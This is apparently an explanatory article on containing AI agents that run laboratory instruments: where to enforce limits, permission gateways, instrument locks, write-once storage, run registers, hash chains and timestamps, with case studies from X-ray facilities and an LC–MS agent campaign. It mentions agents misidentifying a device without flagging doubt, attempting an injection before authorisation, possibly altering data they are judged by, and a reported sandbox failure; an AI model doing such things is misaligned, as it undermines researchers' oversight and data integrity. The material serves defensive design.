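
A rule such as "never inject more than 1 microlitre" could go in the agent's written instructions, in the software that carries its requests, or in the instrument itself. The following table compares five such places, starting with the one closest to the language model.

| Place | Whose requests it covers | Rules it suits | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt, the agent's written instructions | Only the agent's, and not reliably | Advice on procedure | The model may misread or misapply the rule |
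| Agent process, the program that runs the model and passes on its requests | Those of that agent | Allowed wells, number of injections | Other programs don't pass through it |
| Tool server, a separate program that offers functions such as "acquire an image" | Those of every agent or script that uses the server | Approved methods, ranges for each parameter | Some programs may connect to the instrument directly |
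| Control-system gateway, a relay between the agent's computer and the network that controls the instruments | Those of every program that connects through it | Which readings are visible and which settings are writable | A permitted change may still be a poor choice for the experiment |
| Firmware, the software inside the device | Everyone's, including staff | Travel ranges, speeds, exposure limits | A setting can be safe for the device and wrong for the measurement |

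*Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* (Du, Yin and colleagues, 2026) recommends treating an agent as a fallible operator. Physical limits should be enforced in the firmware or control system where possible, and otherwise in ordinary program code, rather than in the prompt. A request outside the limits should fail before it reaches the hardware.

Rules placed lower in the table are harder to bypass by accident, but they can use less information about the experiment. Firmware can stop a motor at the end of its track, but it has no information about which wells belong to a study or whether a repeat injection is justified. A limit of 20 injections per study therefore has to be enforced higher up, in software that has a record of the study. A laboratory that wants both kinds of rule has to enforce them in more than one place.

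Lightfall, a control platform in testing at the Advanced Light Source in Berkeley, lets users ask an embedded agent to move motors and run scans at a beamline, a station where X-rays from the source reach an experiment. Pandolfi, Guenzing and colleagues (2026) report in *Lightfall* that the functions available to the agent depend on the user's login, so a staff session can change device settings that an ordinary session cannot. Motor moves beyond a set distance need the operator's approval, and a logbook records every function call with its parameters.

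These controls are meant to reduce inadvertent mistakes and show afterwards who did what, but Pandolfi and colleagues write that they "are not a primary safety mechanism". Device controllers and independent hardware systems protect people and equipment by rejecting unsafe commands from anyone, human or agent.

A laboratory can rely on hardware protections to keep equipment and people safe, but not to keep data accurate. A device controller will block a command that would drive a detector into a wall, but it will accept an exposure time that is safe for the detector and overstates a signal. The laboratory therefore needs separate rules for data integrity at the lower levels of the control system, such as a gateway rule that makes gain and calibration settings read-only for the agent.

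### Recommendations from the Advanced Photon Source

Du and colleagues work at the Advanced Photon Source, an X-ray facility at Argonne where many research groups share instruments. Their advice draws on agents already deployed there, but they report no trials measuring how often each safeguard prevents an error.

Du and colleagues recommend a dedicated gateway for agents. Many facilities control their hardware through a system called EPICS, in which each reading or setting is a named "process variable", such as a motor's position. The gateway would make a chosen subset of these variables read-only and allow writing only to those a particular task needs. Because the gateway sits between the agent's computer and the control system, changing the agent's code can't lift the restriction. They consider it the most robust place to separate reading from writing. It is also a convenient place to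 log the agent's traffic and limit how fast it sends commands.

Du and colleagues recommend similar restrictions on the computer that runs the agent. The agent gets a dedicated account without administrative rights, and experiment inputs are mounted read-only. It can then read the input files but write only to designated scratch and output folders. In the LC–MS example, a bug in the agent's analysis script could ruin the script's own output but could not overwrite the file the 480 came from. However, the mount restricts only the agent's account, and other accounts keep whatever rights the storage system gives them.

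Passwords and access keys should stay with the service that needs them whenever possible. The agent asks that service to run a measurement, and the service logs in to the instrument. An agent that never holds them can't leak them, paste them into a script or use them for something else.

The last recommendation is a single lock for each instrument. Two authorized programs can still spoil each other's work, for example if one moves a motor while the other is scanning. With the lock in place, only its holder can change the instrument's state, and other requests to change it wait or fail. The lock records its owner and expires safely if the owner crashes, and an operator can revoke it. It should sit at the closest point to the hardware that agents, graphical interfaces and staff scripts all share. A lock inside the agent process prevents that agent from sending two commands at once but does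 not block commands from a colleague's notebook.

BAIT MCP, a tool server that works with the software structure shared by dozens of Argonne beamlines, passes an agent's requests to a queue server that runs one operation at a time. The agent can read a motor's position during a scan because readings run in the background. The queue server refuses a command to move the motor because the scan already occupies the slot that the command needs.

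Du and colleagues state two limits of this arrangement. The queue server can't block commands that reach the hardware by another route, such as an operator moving a motor by hand. BAIT MCP carries out some commands immediately, without human review, because its developers left confirmation to the program that runs the agent. If that program doesn't ask for confirmation, nobody reviews the command. This can happen even when each component works as designed, if whoever combines them doesn't check which one is responsible for review.

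Least privilege can also apply within a single agent system. APEXA, which helps Argonne users analyse X-ray diffraction data, routes each question to one of five specialists, each with access to only some of its 60 tools. The specialist that controls motors has no tool for making destructive changes to files.

The approach is harder to apply to the accelerator that supplies the X-rays. Every beamline depends on the accelerator, which has one control system with a few million channels and no natural boundaries between instruments. Most agent work there is read-only. Where an agent may write, software called Osprey checks each command against a list of permitted channels and their limits.

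### The Toronto experiment

Liu and colleagues combined several of these measures on a working LC–MS instrument. Their chemists wanted to turn p-toluidine into 4,4'-dimethylazobenzene, an azo compound of the kind used in dyes. They prepared a 28-well plate by hand, with six oxidant systems at four amounts each plus four controls. The agent chose the order of measurements, interpreted the results and ranked the oxidants.

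Before the main series of runs, which Liu and colleagues call a campaign, the agent drafted its limits from the researcher's instructions: the objective, the measure of success, the instrument method, the injection volume, the permitted wells and the maximum number of injections. The researcher approved these limits and separately switched on agent execution. The agent could then measure any permitted well without asking again.

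A request to inject a well passed through four stages:

1. The agent process checked the request against the approved limits and the method, and confirmed that execution was on and the emergency stop was off.
2. The laboratory's database service confirmed that the sample existed in a project the researcher had access to, and created a measurement record before the request joined the queue.
3. A device service on the instrument's computer claimed the instrument, checked that the method was on its approved list, and confirmed that the queue had room.
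4. A final check looked for runs that had failed to start.

Creating the record in the second stage, before any result exists, helps address trial injections in drug laboratories. The agent can't delete records, so the entry for a run remains even if the result is unfavorable. The agent also can't approve its own campaign, exceed the injection limit or alter the history of its tool calls.

Results reached the agent by a separate route. The instrument's computer uploaded each finished file to the database. A background program called the "watcher", which contained no language model, checked the database for new results. It copied the files into the agent's workspace and started the agent's next turn. Because the agent analysed copies, a mistake in its workspace would not have changed the file in the database.

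The agent identified potassium permanganate as the best oxidant. The best wells of the next three oxidant systems gave only 7% to 8% as much product. A separate integration in the instrument maker's software identified the same well as best, and a synthesised reference sample confirmed the product's identity. During the longest stretch without a message from the researcher, nearly eight and a half hours, the agent submitted 13 wells and analysed 16 results.

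#### The twelve refusals

The agent made 465 tool calls in the main campaign room, including reading and analysis as well as requests to the instrument. The software refused or deferred 12 of them, all in the first 52 minutes.

| Reason | Requests | Enforced by |
|---|---|---|
| Execution not yet switched on | 1 | Agent process |
| Campaign already existed | 2 | Agent process |
| Same call repeated | 3 | Agent process |
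| Well already in the queue | 3 | Agent process |
| Another session was using the instrument | 2 | Device service |
| Instrument queue full | 1 | Device service |

Most of these refusals stopped the agent from queuing the same well twice or colliding with another user, which saves samples and instrument time but has little to do with the integrity of the results. The clearest test of authority was in the first row, where the agent tried to inject a sample before the researcher had switched on execution. The software blocked the request, and the agent posted it in the project room for the researcher to review.

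No submission used an unapproved method, and the agent never exceeded its injection limit. The campaign therefore provides little evidence about whether those two checks work, since neither had to block anything. The researchers also did not test the emergency stop in physical operation. A stronger test would send deliberately invalid requests to every check, including requests that bypass the agent process and go straight to the device service.

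Such a test would matter because the agent process enforced nine of the 12 refusals and also checks the limits on wells and injections. The agent process is a trust boundary only if the agent can't change it. The agent can write and run Python code, which Liu and colleagues confine to a sandbox, an isolated environment with restricted access to the rest of the computer. The injection limit therefore depends partly on that sandbox. The approved-method list is better protected because the device service enforces it on another machine.

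None of the four stages checked the agent's calculations. In its UV measurements, the agent compared the product and the internal standard using different, narrow wavelength bands, while the maker's software used the signal across all wavelengths. The software's ratios were lower by a median of 14%, a bigger difference than that between 0.48 and 0.54. This did not distort the ranking because it affected all the wells in roughly the same way. An agent that changed the bands from one well to the next could alter the ranking without exceeding its permissions.

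#### Replaying the plate

The researcher had asked for every well to be measured, so the physical campaign couldn't show how good the agent's choices are under a tight injection limit. Liu and colleagues therefore replaced the instrument with a simulator that returned the saved file for a well once the agent had selected it. The agent, its tools, the watcher and the submission checks stayed the same. They ran 23 simulated campaigns using Claude Opus 5, with limits from 1 to 28 injections.

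| Injection limit | Campaigns | Campaigns that found the best well | Chance with random selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 4% |
| 2 | 3 | 0 | 7% |
| 4 | 3 | 2 | 14% |
| 8 | 3 | 3 | 29% |
| 12 to 28 | 11 | 11 | 43% to 100% |

The agent typically reached the best well at about its seventh injection, against an average of 14.5 for a random order. If each campaign had a 29% chance of finding the best well within eight injections, all three would succeed only about 2% of the time. Random order is a weak baseline, though, because a chemist would probably try the highest amount of each oxidant first, which would take only six injections and would include the best well. Liu and colleagues did not compare the agent with simple strategies like this one, and they used a single plate.

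The replays show that an agent can do useful work without controlling the instrument's settings or files. They also show that an injection limit can change how an agent searches. In the one campaign with a limit of 28, enough for the whole plate, the agent worked through the wells in order and did not measure the best one until its 21st injection. Whoever sets the limit therefore influences the experiment as well as its cost.

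### The change from 20 injections to 30

The researcher approved a limit of 20 injections for the physical campaign, then about 20 minutes later decided to measure every well and raised the limit to 30. The interface had no way to amend an approved campaign, so the new number was written directly into the campaign record, outside the approval step.

A person with the authority to set the limit changed it for a sensible reason, and Liu and colleagues disclose the episode as a limitation of their design. The campaign used exactly 20 injections, so it would have fitted within the original limit.

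The software checked each request against whatever limit was in the record. After the limit was changed to 30, a 21st injection would have passed every check, whether the change came from a researcher's decision, a typing error or a faulty script. The agent couldn't alter the limit with the tools it had, but the limit was reliable only if every other program and person with write access to the record also left it unchanged.

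The limit also matters to readers because extra injections allow repeats. In this campaign the agent repeated three wells, two of which had given poor or unusable data. A reader who sees a limit of 30 should be able to find out that it was raised from 20 after the work had started.

Scientists often have good reasons to change a plan, and without an approved way to do so, they must either abandon the change or bypass the controls. The solution is to allow amendments, which are recorded and approved changes to something already fixed. Each amendment would include the old limit, the new one, the reason, the time and the approver's name. The system could then block direct writes to the record, because nobody would need them for ordinary work.

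### Gaps that permissions leave

Permissions are often broader than the task requires. In Lightfall, an agent's permissions depend on who is logged in, so an agent that only needs to read a temperature may also be able to move motors if a staff member is using it. Outside programs, including coding agents on a scientist's own computer, can also connect. Once the user approves one, it has the user's access for the rest of the session. The Toronto system at least logs the researcher's name and the agent's identity for every operation on its records.

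A permitted request can also be a mistake. In a Lightfall session in May 2026, a scientist asked the agent to build a control panel for moving samples. The agent matched one of the names in the request to the wrong device without flagging any doubt, and the scientist corrected it later in the session. If an agent is allowed to use both devices, a permission check will not catch this kind of error.

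Trusted services that hold credentials and act on an agent's behalf create another gap, because they usually have more rights than the agent does. Such a service must check whom each request is for and whether that person may have the result, or the agent will effectively gain the service's rights. The Toronto database service does this by applying the researcher's project access to each request. Du and colleagues raise the same concern about shared summaries, which can reveal restricted records to people not allowed to open them. They also warn against treating a remembered approval as permission for a later action.

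These boundaries are harder to maintain when agents write their own control code instead of calling approved functions, or when the design relies on sandboxes. Software isolation failed to keep about 1,200 agents apart during an OpenAI evaluation in July 2026, according to an August report by the evaluation group METR and Redwood Research, summarised in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026).

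Finally, permissions apply only to the routes they cover. The limit of 30 was entered through one uncovered route, and an operator who moves a motor by hand at Argonne uses another. People need some of these routes to repair the instrument when the software fails. A laboratory can limit these routes to a few named people and log their use, but an administrator who can repair the file server can usually delete files from it as well.

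## Write-once storage for raw data

A write-once store, which refuses to overwrite or delete records for a set period, can protect raw data even from an administrator.

Several familiar kinds of storage work similarly. Suppose a faulty script tries to save different data under the name of well C3's original file.

| Storage | What happens to the original | Who can still destroy it |
|---|---|---|
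| Backup | It survives if a backup ran before the change, until the system reuses that backup's space | Whoever runs the backups |
| Read-only folder | It survives because the save fails | The folder's owner or an administrator, who can restore write access |
| Versioned store | It survives as an older version | Anyone with permission to delete old versions |
| Append-only log | It stays in place, and the new entry goes after it | Anyone who can edit the log outside its normal software |
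| Write-once store | It survives because the save fails or creates a separate version | Depending on the lock, nobody or a few people with an override |

Backups protect mainly against accidents, and they cover only data that existed when the last copy was made. AGIT's *Guidelines for the Acquisition and Processing of Electronic Raw Data* (2025) gives the example of an HPLC computer with weekly backups. If its storage fails just before the next backup, the laboratory loses the week's data, about 700 runs at 100 runs a day.

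Regulators also use the word "backup" in different ways. In US drug rules it means a true copy that the firm keeps for the whole retention period, and FDA's *Data Integrity and Compliance With Drug CGMP* (2018) excludes temporary copies made in case of a crash. OECD's guidance on data integrity (2021) uses the word for copies made for recovery and adds that they do not replace an archive. A laboratory with a write-once store still needs a second copy elsewhere, because preventing changes to the data does not protect the disk from physical damage such as a flood.

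### Retention locks

A retention lock prevents a stored file from being deleted or replaced before a set date. *Locking objects with Object Lock*, the AWS manual for Amazon's cloud version, describes two modes. In governance mode, users with a special permission can shorten or remove the lock. In compliance mode, nobody can, including the root user, who otherwise has full control of the account. Anyone with permission to set a lock can extend it.

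Default settings can undermine a governance lock. On Storj, another cloud service, the account owner and every user with default project access can override governance locks unless someone restricts their permissions, according to Storj's *Object Lock*. A laboratory that gave its agent default access would also let the agent override these locks.

On Amazon's service, a lock set on an individual file overrides the default for its "bucket", the container that holds it. A misconfigured upload program could therefore lock a file for only one day in a bucket meant to keep everything for ten years. The bucket's owner can prevent this by setting a minimum lock period.

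A locked file can also become hidden. If a user sends Amazon's service an ordinary delete request, the service reports success and places a "delete marker" on top of the file. The locked version remains, but a program that requests the file by name no longer gets it. If someone saves new data under the same name, the program gets the new data instead. Analysis software should therefore request the raw file by its version number, which the laboratory records when it locks the file.

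### Who administers the store

If the chemist whose paper reports a 12.5% improvement can also override the store's write protection, readers have only her word that the unfavourable runs are still there, even if she never uses the override. FDA therefore recommends that system administrators be independent of the people responsible for a record's content. OECD says as few people as possible should have administrator access. The World Health Organization's *Guideline on data integrity* puts archived records from safety studies under independent data management staff for the whole retention period.

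An agent should not administer the store either. With administrator rights, it could delete raw data by mistake, for instance by running a clean-up script that removes "temporary" files to free space. It may also have an incentive to alter the data, because people judge it by the results in the store.

Small laboratories may not have anyone independent to run the store. OECD's *Frequently asked questions good laboratory practice* calls for case-by-case decisions on whether one person can be both archivist and study director, depending on workload and conflicts of interest. A university group could ask its department's IT staff to run the store.

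The laboratory could also use compliance mode, which makes the administrator's independence less important because the administrator can't shorten the locks. But mistakes then last as long as the lock. If someone sets a ten-year lock on a folder of test files, the laboratory pays to store them for ten years. AWS suggests testing retention settings in governance mode first.

### From the instrument to a locked record

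For an LC–MS run on well C3, a sound sequence from measurement to lock would be:

1. Register the run. A service that the agent can't change issues the next number, say 1048, and saves it with the well, the method, the requester and the time. The instrument starts only after the service has saved this entry.
2. Close the file. The instrument's software writes the signal to its own disk and closes the file when the run ends. A program that copies the file earlier may get only part of it. FDA expects laboratories to save chromatography data after every injection, including aborted ones, and not at the end of a set.
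3. Transfer the file. A separate program with its own account copies it toward the store.
4. Compare checksums. A checksum is a short value calculated from a file's contents. The program calculates one for the original and one for the copy, and if they differ it copies the file again.
5. Lock the copy. The store sets the retention date, and the service adds the file's version number to the entry for run 1048. Only then may the instrument's computer delete its own copy.
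6. Give the agent a read-only copy.

Comparing files before locking them prevents the store from keeping a truncated file for years. The laboratory could add the correct version later, but it would have to explain why there are two versions.

The transfer often needs an intermediate folder because many instruments save to an ordinary shared folder, and some locked stores can't also serve as one. According to VAST Data's *S3 Object Locking Overview*, customers can't turn on locking for storage that is also open to the common file-sharing protocols, SMB and NFS. Files in the intermediate folder have no lock, so the laboratory has to restrict access to it and empty it quickly.

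### Why registration comes first

Suppose an agent measures well C3 twelve times, in runs 1041 to 1052. Run 1048 gives an unusually low ratio, and its file never reaches the store. The store then holds eleven complete, unaltered files, and no check on those files can reveal that there was a twelfth. Numbering the files on arrival wouldn't help, because they would be numbered 1 to 11 with no gap. If the register issued the run numbers before the runs began, it would have an entry for 1048 with no matching file in the store.

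Laboratories that keep paper records have long done the same thing. The FDA recommends bound notebooks with numbered pages because a missing page is easy to spot, and the OECD wants laboratories to compare the number of forms issued with the number filled in.

A gap in the run numbers shows that a run is missing but not why. If 2% of runs abort for innocent reasons, a laboratory with 100 runs a day has about 730 gaps a year, and a gap that hides an unwanted result would not stand out. Every run number therefore needs a closing entry, either the locked file's version number or the reason for the failure, and someone has to look into the failures while people still remember them.

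The register also covers only runs that go through it, and a person at the instrument may be able to start one by hand. If the instrument keeps its own count of injections, comparing that count with the register's total would reveal any discrepancy.

### The Swiss guidelines

AGIT is a working group of Swiss inspectors and industry representatives. Its non-binding guidelines cover good laboratory practice (GLP), the quality rules for safety studies of chemicals and medicines. The guidelines explain how risks to raw data depend on the way a laboratory connects its instruments, but they don't mention AI agents.

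AGIT distinguishes four levels of integration between an instrument and a LIMS (laboratory information management system), a database that links samples and studies to measurements. At the first level, the instrument stands alone, with no LIMS. At the second, an operator enters the instrument's data into the LIMS. At the third, the LIMS prepares the list of runs and manages data entry, while the instrument's own software takes the measurements. At the fourth, a fully integrated laboratory, the LIMS controls everything from the list of runs to the report.

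If the LIMS prepares the list of runs, it can also serve as the register. Otherwise the laboratory needs a separate register, because the list may exist only on the instrument's computer, beside the files it should be used to check.

Manual transfer is a weak point. In one of AGIT's examples, an infrared spectrometer stores its files locally, and someone copies them to the LIMS and may miss a few. AGIT recommends a documented check of the copied files against the list of recorded spectra.

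Automation removes that error but can introduce others. For example, after a software update, an instrument may misread the list it receives from the LIMS and measure samples with the wrong settings. Full integration also gives one system's administrators control over the list of runs, the data and the processing. That seems a good reason to keep the raw files in a store that someone else administers.

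AGIT forbids study staff to delete or obscure raw data and requires an audit trail of changes, but it does not require write-once storage. Systems that do not allow changes, such as a temperature logger with adequate storage, need no audit trail. A write-once store could therefore save reviewers some work, although they would still have to review how people or agents processed the data.

### OpenSDL's event ledger

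A run register is usually a database, and its entries need protection too. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe OpenSDL, a control system for self-driving laboratories, in *Making Self-Driving Laboratories Auditable*. Its working version uses SQLite, a common database program, to record commands, device events and the raw bytes that devices send.

Zhang and colleagues describe this log as append-only in its "application behavior", meaning that OpenSDL itself only adds entries. Protecting the log from a privileged user would take further access controls and tamper-evident storage. SQLite keeps its database in an ordinary file, so an administrator who can write to that file could change an old entry without using OpenSDL. The same weakness let someone write the Toronto experiment's new injection limit directly into the campaign record.

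A laboratory could limit the problem by saving a copy of the register to the write-once store every hour. If someone later changed an old entry, it would no longer match the locked copies. Entries added since the last copy would be unprotected unless the laboratory also linked them with hashes.

The researchers also propose a more detailed event ledger that would record six kinds of event: a proposed action, the decision of a safety check, the command sent to the device, the device's acknowledgement, completion, and any step to undo the action. Each entry would list the events that led to it. A run that started but never finished would appear as a command with no matching completion event.

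Under the proposal, OpenSDL would send a new command only after it had durably saved the proposed action and the safety decision. This is the same rule as registering a run before it starts. It would reduce availability, because a full disk or a crashed database would stop new experiments.

The working version of the ledger stamps each event with the time it arrives, so a delayed message can make events appear in the wrong order. The proposed version would also record the device's own time, a reading from a clock that never runs backward, and the known differences between clocks.

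Most of OpenSDL is still a proposal. The control engine, the device connections and the SQLite log exist, but the event ledger, the safety checks and the AI model that would choose actions do not yet exist as tested systems. Zhang and colleagues report no hardware trials of the whole framework. OpenSDL therefore offers useful design ideas, but no evidence yet that the ledger would work in a busy laboratory.

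### Storage costs and data reduction

Many chemistry laboratories can store all their raw data cheaply. A hundred runs a day at 50 MB each produce 5 GB a day, or about 1.8 TB a year. Swiss GLP rules require laboratories to keep data for at least ten years, which would take about 18 TB, or 37 TB with a second copy elsewhere. A few large hard disks can hold both copies.

A fast imaging detector that produces 1 GB a second fills 86 TB a day, as much as the chemistry laboratory produces in 47 years. Ten years of continuous operation would fill about 315,000 TB. A facility with such a detector has to discard data. Locks make this harder because nobody can free the space early, and the instrument has to stop if the store fills up.

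Lossless compression saves space without discarding information, but other methods, such as averaging images or dropping those that look empty, discard it permanently. If the facility keeps only the reduced file, that file becomes the raw data, as with the Orbitrap's RAW file. An agent that controlled the reduction could then affect the result before any data reached the store, so the facility itself should set a fixed reduction rule and save the rule's settings with each file.

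One compromise would be to lock the full data for three days and the reduced data for ten years. The three-day store would need about 260 TB. With a hundredfold reduction, the long-term store would grow by about 315 TB a year. The facility could also keep a random 0.1% of the unreduced images, about 86 GB a day, so that people could later check what the reduction removed.

### When deletion is legitimate

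Even when a firm has sound scientific grounds for excluding a test, FDA expects it to keep the original data and the investigation that justifies the exclusion.

A ten-year compliance lock would prevent a laboratory from deleting personal data, which it may have to do if a patient whose DNA it sequenced withdraws consent. Labelling files with codes and keeping the names in a separate, erasable table helps with many measurements, but not enough with a genome, which can identify a person without a name.

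Another method is to encrypt each patient's files with a separate key. When the laboratory has to delete the files, it destroys the key, and the encrypted files remain in storage but nobody can read them. The laboratory would have to check that this counts as deletion under the law that applies to it. Because anyone who holds the keys can make a patient's files unreadable, destroying a key should require two people's approval.

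A laboratory can also start with short locks and extend them, even in compliance mode. If the end date is unknown, Amazon's service can keep a file locked while a "hold" is on and for a fixed time after someone releases it. A laboratory could release the hold when it publishes a paper and keep the data for ten years from then.

Whichever method the laboratory uses, the register should keep the run number, the deletion date, the reason and the approver's name, because without them a lawful deletion looks the same as a suppressed result.

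### What a locked store leaves uncovered

Write-once storage preserves whatever is written to it, including false data. In one of AGIT's examples, someone loads samples in an order that does not match the programmed list. If someone swaps the samples in wells C3 and C4 this way, the store will lock both files under the wrong labels. The laboratory then has to add a correction that points to the locked files, and anyone who opens them without reading the correction will still be misled.

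AWS notes that even in compliance mode, an administrator can delete a locked file early by deleting the whole account. The account should therefore belong to the institution, not the research group, and the second copy should be in an account with a different owner. In a laboratory that runs its own store, someone with a key to the server room can still destroy the disks. The register would show which files were missing, but the data would be gone.

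The hardest gap to close is the time between measurement and locking. In the HPLC system with weekly backups, files stay on the instrument's computer until the sequence of runs has finished. With 96 wells at ten minutes each, the first file would wait nearly 16 hours. Transferring each file as soon as its run ends could cut the wait to a minute or two, but the file could still be altered during that time. If that happens, the two checksums will match, because the program calculates both from the altered file. Detecting the change requires a fingerprint made when the instrument first wrote the data.

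## Hashing and signing data at the instrument

A cryptographic hash can serve as that fingerprint. If the instrument's computer calculates the hash of run 1048's file as soon as it closes the file, anyone who receives the file later can repeat the calculation and compare the two hashes. But someone who can replace the file can usually replace a hash stored beside it. A laboratory therefore has to link its hashes together, sign them and give copies to someone outside the laboratory.

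### What a hash function guarantees

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short value of fixed length. SHA-256, a common choice, produces 32 bytes, which people usually write as 64 letters and digits. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing a single bit gives a completely different one.

A laboratory relies on two properties of the hash function. Second-preimage resistance means that nobody can feasibly find a different file with the same hash as an existing one, so nobody can feasibly replace run 1048's file without changing the hash. Collision resistance means that nobody can feasibly find any two different files with the same hash. This guards against someone who prepares two versions of a file, registers one and later produces the other.

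Collisions are easier to find because any matching pair will do. For SHA-256, a brute-force search for one takes about 2¹²⁸ attempts, compared with about 2²⁵⁶ for a second preimage. At a billion billion attempts a second, 2¹²⁸ attempts would take roughly 11 trillion years. Researchers have been able to produce collisions for MD5, an older function, since 2004. MD5 still catches accidental damage, but a new system has no good reason to use it. The National Research Council's *Record Integrity and Authenticity* (2005), which advises the US National Archives, recommends that an archive be ready to change its algorithms, since people may find weaknesses in any of them.

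### A chain of three runs

Hashing each file separately does not fix the order of the files or show that an entry has disappeared. In a hash chain, the program calculates each new entry from the previous entry, the new file's hash and the new file's metadata:

*h*ᵢ = H(*h*ᵢ₋₁ || H(fileᵢ) || metadataᵢ)

H is the hash function, and || means joining the pieces end to end. The chain starts from an agreed value *h*₀, such as the hash of the study plan.

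*Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) recommends tying each operation to a stable sample identifier, the protocol and device versions, the calibration state, the conditions the equipment actually reached, and evidence that the operation physically took place. A program can record all of these in the metadata when the run ends.

Everyone who checks the chain must hash exactly the same bytes. Writing a flow rate as 0.4 in one program and 0.40 in another would change the hash of that entry and of every later one. *Self-Verifying Measurement Records* (Alpay and Başaran, 2026) therefore fixes the field order, spacing, text encoding and format of each decimal number before hashing. Its records hold speed measurements of computer chips, but laboratory metadata would need the same rules.

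Suppose a laboratory records runs 1047, 1048 and 1049 as files 1, 2 and 3 and sends *h*₃ to a colleague at another university that evening. The next day, someone changes file 2. Four checks can reveal the change, depending on how much of the chain that person also rewrites.

| Check | Only file 2 changed | Stored hash of file 2 also changed | *h*₂ also recalculated | *h*₃ also recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
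| File 2 matches its stored hash | Fails | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| *h*₂ matches *h*₁, the hash of file 2 and its metadata | Passes | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| *h*₃ matches *h*₂, the hash of file 3 and its metadata | Passes | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| *h*₃ matches the colleague's copy | Passes | Passes | Passes | Fails |

With the colleague's copy, one check fails in every column. Someone who can rewrite the whole chain would otherwise leave a record that passes every test, and a computer can recalculate even a million entries in seconds. A chain that its own author can recompute is therefore little evidence that the record is unaltered until somebody else holds a copy of its latest hash.

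If the colleague also kept *h*₁ and it still matches, the change must be in entry 2 or entry 3. To recover the original file, the laboratory needs another copy of it. The National Research Council likewise notes that cryptographic checks in archives detect tampering but do not prevent or repair it.

### Proving one record out of a million

A journal may want to confirm that the file behind a published result is in the laboratory's record. If that record is a hash chain covering a million runs, the laboratory might have to send the hashes of nearly all of them, about 32 MB, along with their metadata, some of which could be confidential.

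A Merkle tree makes the proof much shorter. The program hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until one value remains, the root. Seven runs give this tree:

```
            root
         /        \
      k              l
    /   \          /   \
  g       h       i     j
 / \     / \     / \    |
a   b   c   d   e   f   |
1   2   3   4   5   6   7
```

The laboratory can use an inclusion proof to show that run 4 belongs to the tree. It sends the journal run 4's entry and three hashes, *c*, *g* and *l*. The journal hashes the entry to get *d*, then combines *c* and *d* to get *h*, *g* and *h* to get *k*, and *k* and *l* to get the root. If the result equals a root that the laboratory published earlier, run 4 was in the tree when that root was published.

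The proof needs one hash for each level of the tree. A tree with 20 levels can hold 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 entries, so a proof for one record in a million takes about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes per hash.

*RFC 9162* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, 2021) specifies version 2.0 of Certificate Transparency, a system that records website certificates in public logs, each built as a Merkle tree. Websites use certificates to identify themselves to browsers. Companies called certificate authorities issue them, sometimes to the wrong party. A site's owner can look in the logs for certificates that nobody should have issued. The logs make a bad certificate hard to keep secret, but they do not prevent an authority from issuing one.

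The laboratory must also be able to prove that it has only added entries to the log. Suppose an outside party saved the root, *k*, when the tree held four runs. When the tree holds seven, the laboratory sends *l*, the hash covering the three new runs. The outside party combines *k* with *l* and compares the result with the new root. If someone had altered run 2 since *k* was saved, the two would not match. This is called a consistency proof, and for a million entries it takes at most 21 hashes, or 672 bytes.

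Laurie and colleagues also require the program to put one byte in front of an entry and a different byte in front of a pair of hashes before hashing them. Otherwise, someone could present two joined hashes from the middle of the tree as a record.

The design's specification does not prevent a dishonest log operator from showing different people different trees, each of them consistent. A laboratory could likewise send one root to a journal and another to a funder. The journal and funder would find out only if they compared roots, so it is better to publish each root where everyone sees the same one.

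### Signatures and the signing key

The laboratory needs a digital signature to show who made a record, because a hash alone does not. The signer produces the signature from a hash and a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. Signing *h*₃ covers all three runs because *h*₃ depends on everything before it.

A valid signature shows only that whoever made it could use the private key. If the chemist keeps the key on her laptop, she can sign a changed file as easily as the original. The agent can do the same if its account can read the key. The key should therefore belong to a signing service that neither the agent nor the people judged by the results can administer. The laboratory's IT staff could run it, as they might run the write-once store.

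If the signing service signs whatever it receives, an agent could mistakenly have it sign a simulated file, even if the key is kept secret. The service should accept files only from the instrument's own software and only for runs that the register lists as under way.

A security chip in the instrument's computer, such as a Trusted Platform Module, can hold the key and sign data without releasing the key. *Practical Whole-System Provenance Capture* (2017) describes another use for this chip. As the computer starts, it hashes its software piece by piece and stores a cumulative hash in the chip. Another computer can then request this hash to check that the instrument is running the approved software. The method assumes that nobody has tampered with the hardware.

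Signatures also become less reliable with age. The National Research Council calls them an excellent way to verify recently transmitted data but a poor way to authenticate stored data far into the future. Someone who steals a private key years after the laboratory stopped using it can sign a forged file and give it an old date, so a reader needs other evidence of when the file was signed.

### Timestamps and outside copies

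A trusted timestamp supplies that evidence. Adams, Cain and colleagues (2001), in *RFC 3161*, specify how the service works:

1. The laboratory sends the timestamping authority a hash and, optionally, a large random number.
2. The authority adds the time and a unique serial number, signs the result and sends it back.
3. The laboratory checks the signature, and confirms that the reply contains the right hash and random number.

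The timestamping authority receives only the hash, so the data stay confidential. The timestamp does not identify the laboratory, which must prove authorship another way, such as by signing the hash before sending it.

A timestamp proves that the data existed before a certain time, but not how long before. Someone could timestamp a year-old file today. If run 1048 ends at 10:10 and its timestamp reads 10:11, there was little time to alter the file in between. A timestamp from the following week would leave much more time for changes.

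The specification lets an organisation run its own authority. That may be enough to settle questions between departments, but an outside reader would have to trust the same organisation that produced the data.

Publishing the hashes is a simpler alternative. The National Research Council suggests printing them in a classified advertisement in a major newspaper, because hundreds of libraries keep copies. A laboratory could instead send its latest root each evening to a journal, a funder and a collaborator. Anyone who controls the chain could still rewrite entries made since the last publication, so a laboratory that publishes once a day leaves up to a day's runs exposed. Timestamping every run would shorten that period to about a minute, but a laboratory with a hundred runs a day would have to send a hundred requests a day.

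In *Does the way we write a theory change the program* (2026), a study of programs written by language models, the researchers sealed their plan with a hash and a trusted timestamp. They then assigned the experimental conditions using a public random number that the US standards institute NIST publishes and signs. A reader can check that the seal came before the random number, so the researchers could not have adjusted the plan to suit the assignment. Once an agent has committed to its results, a chemistry laboratory could use the same procedure to choose which wells to re-measure.

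### When a blockchain adds anything

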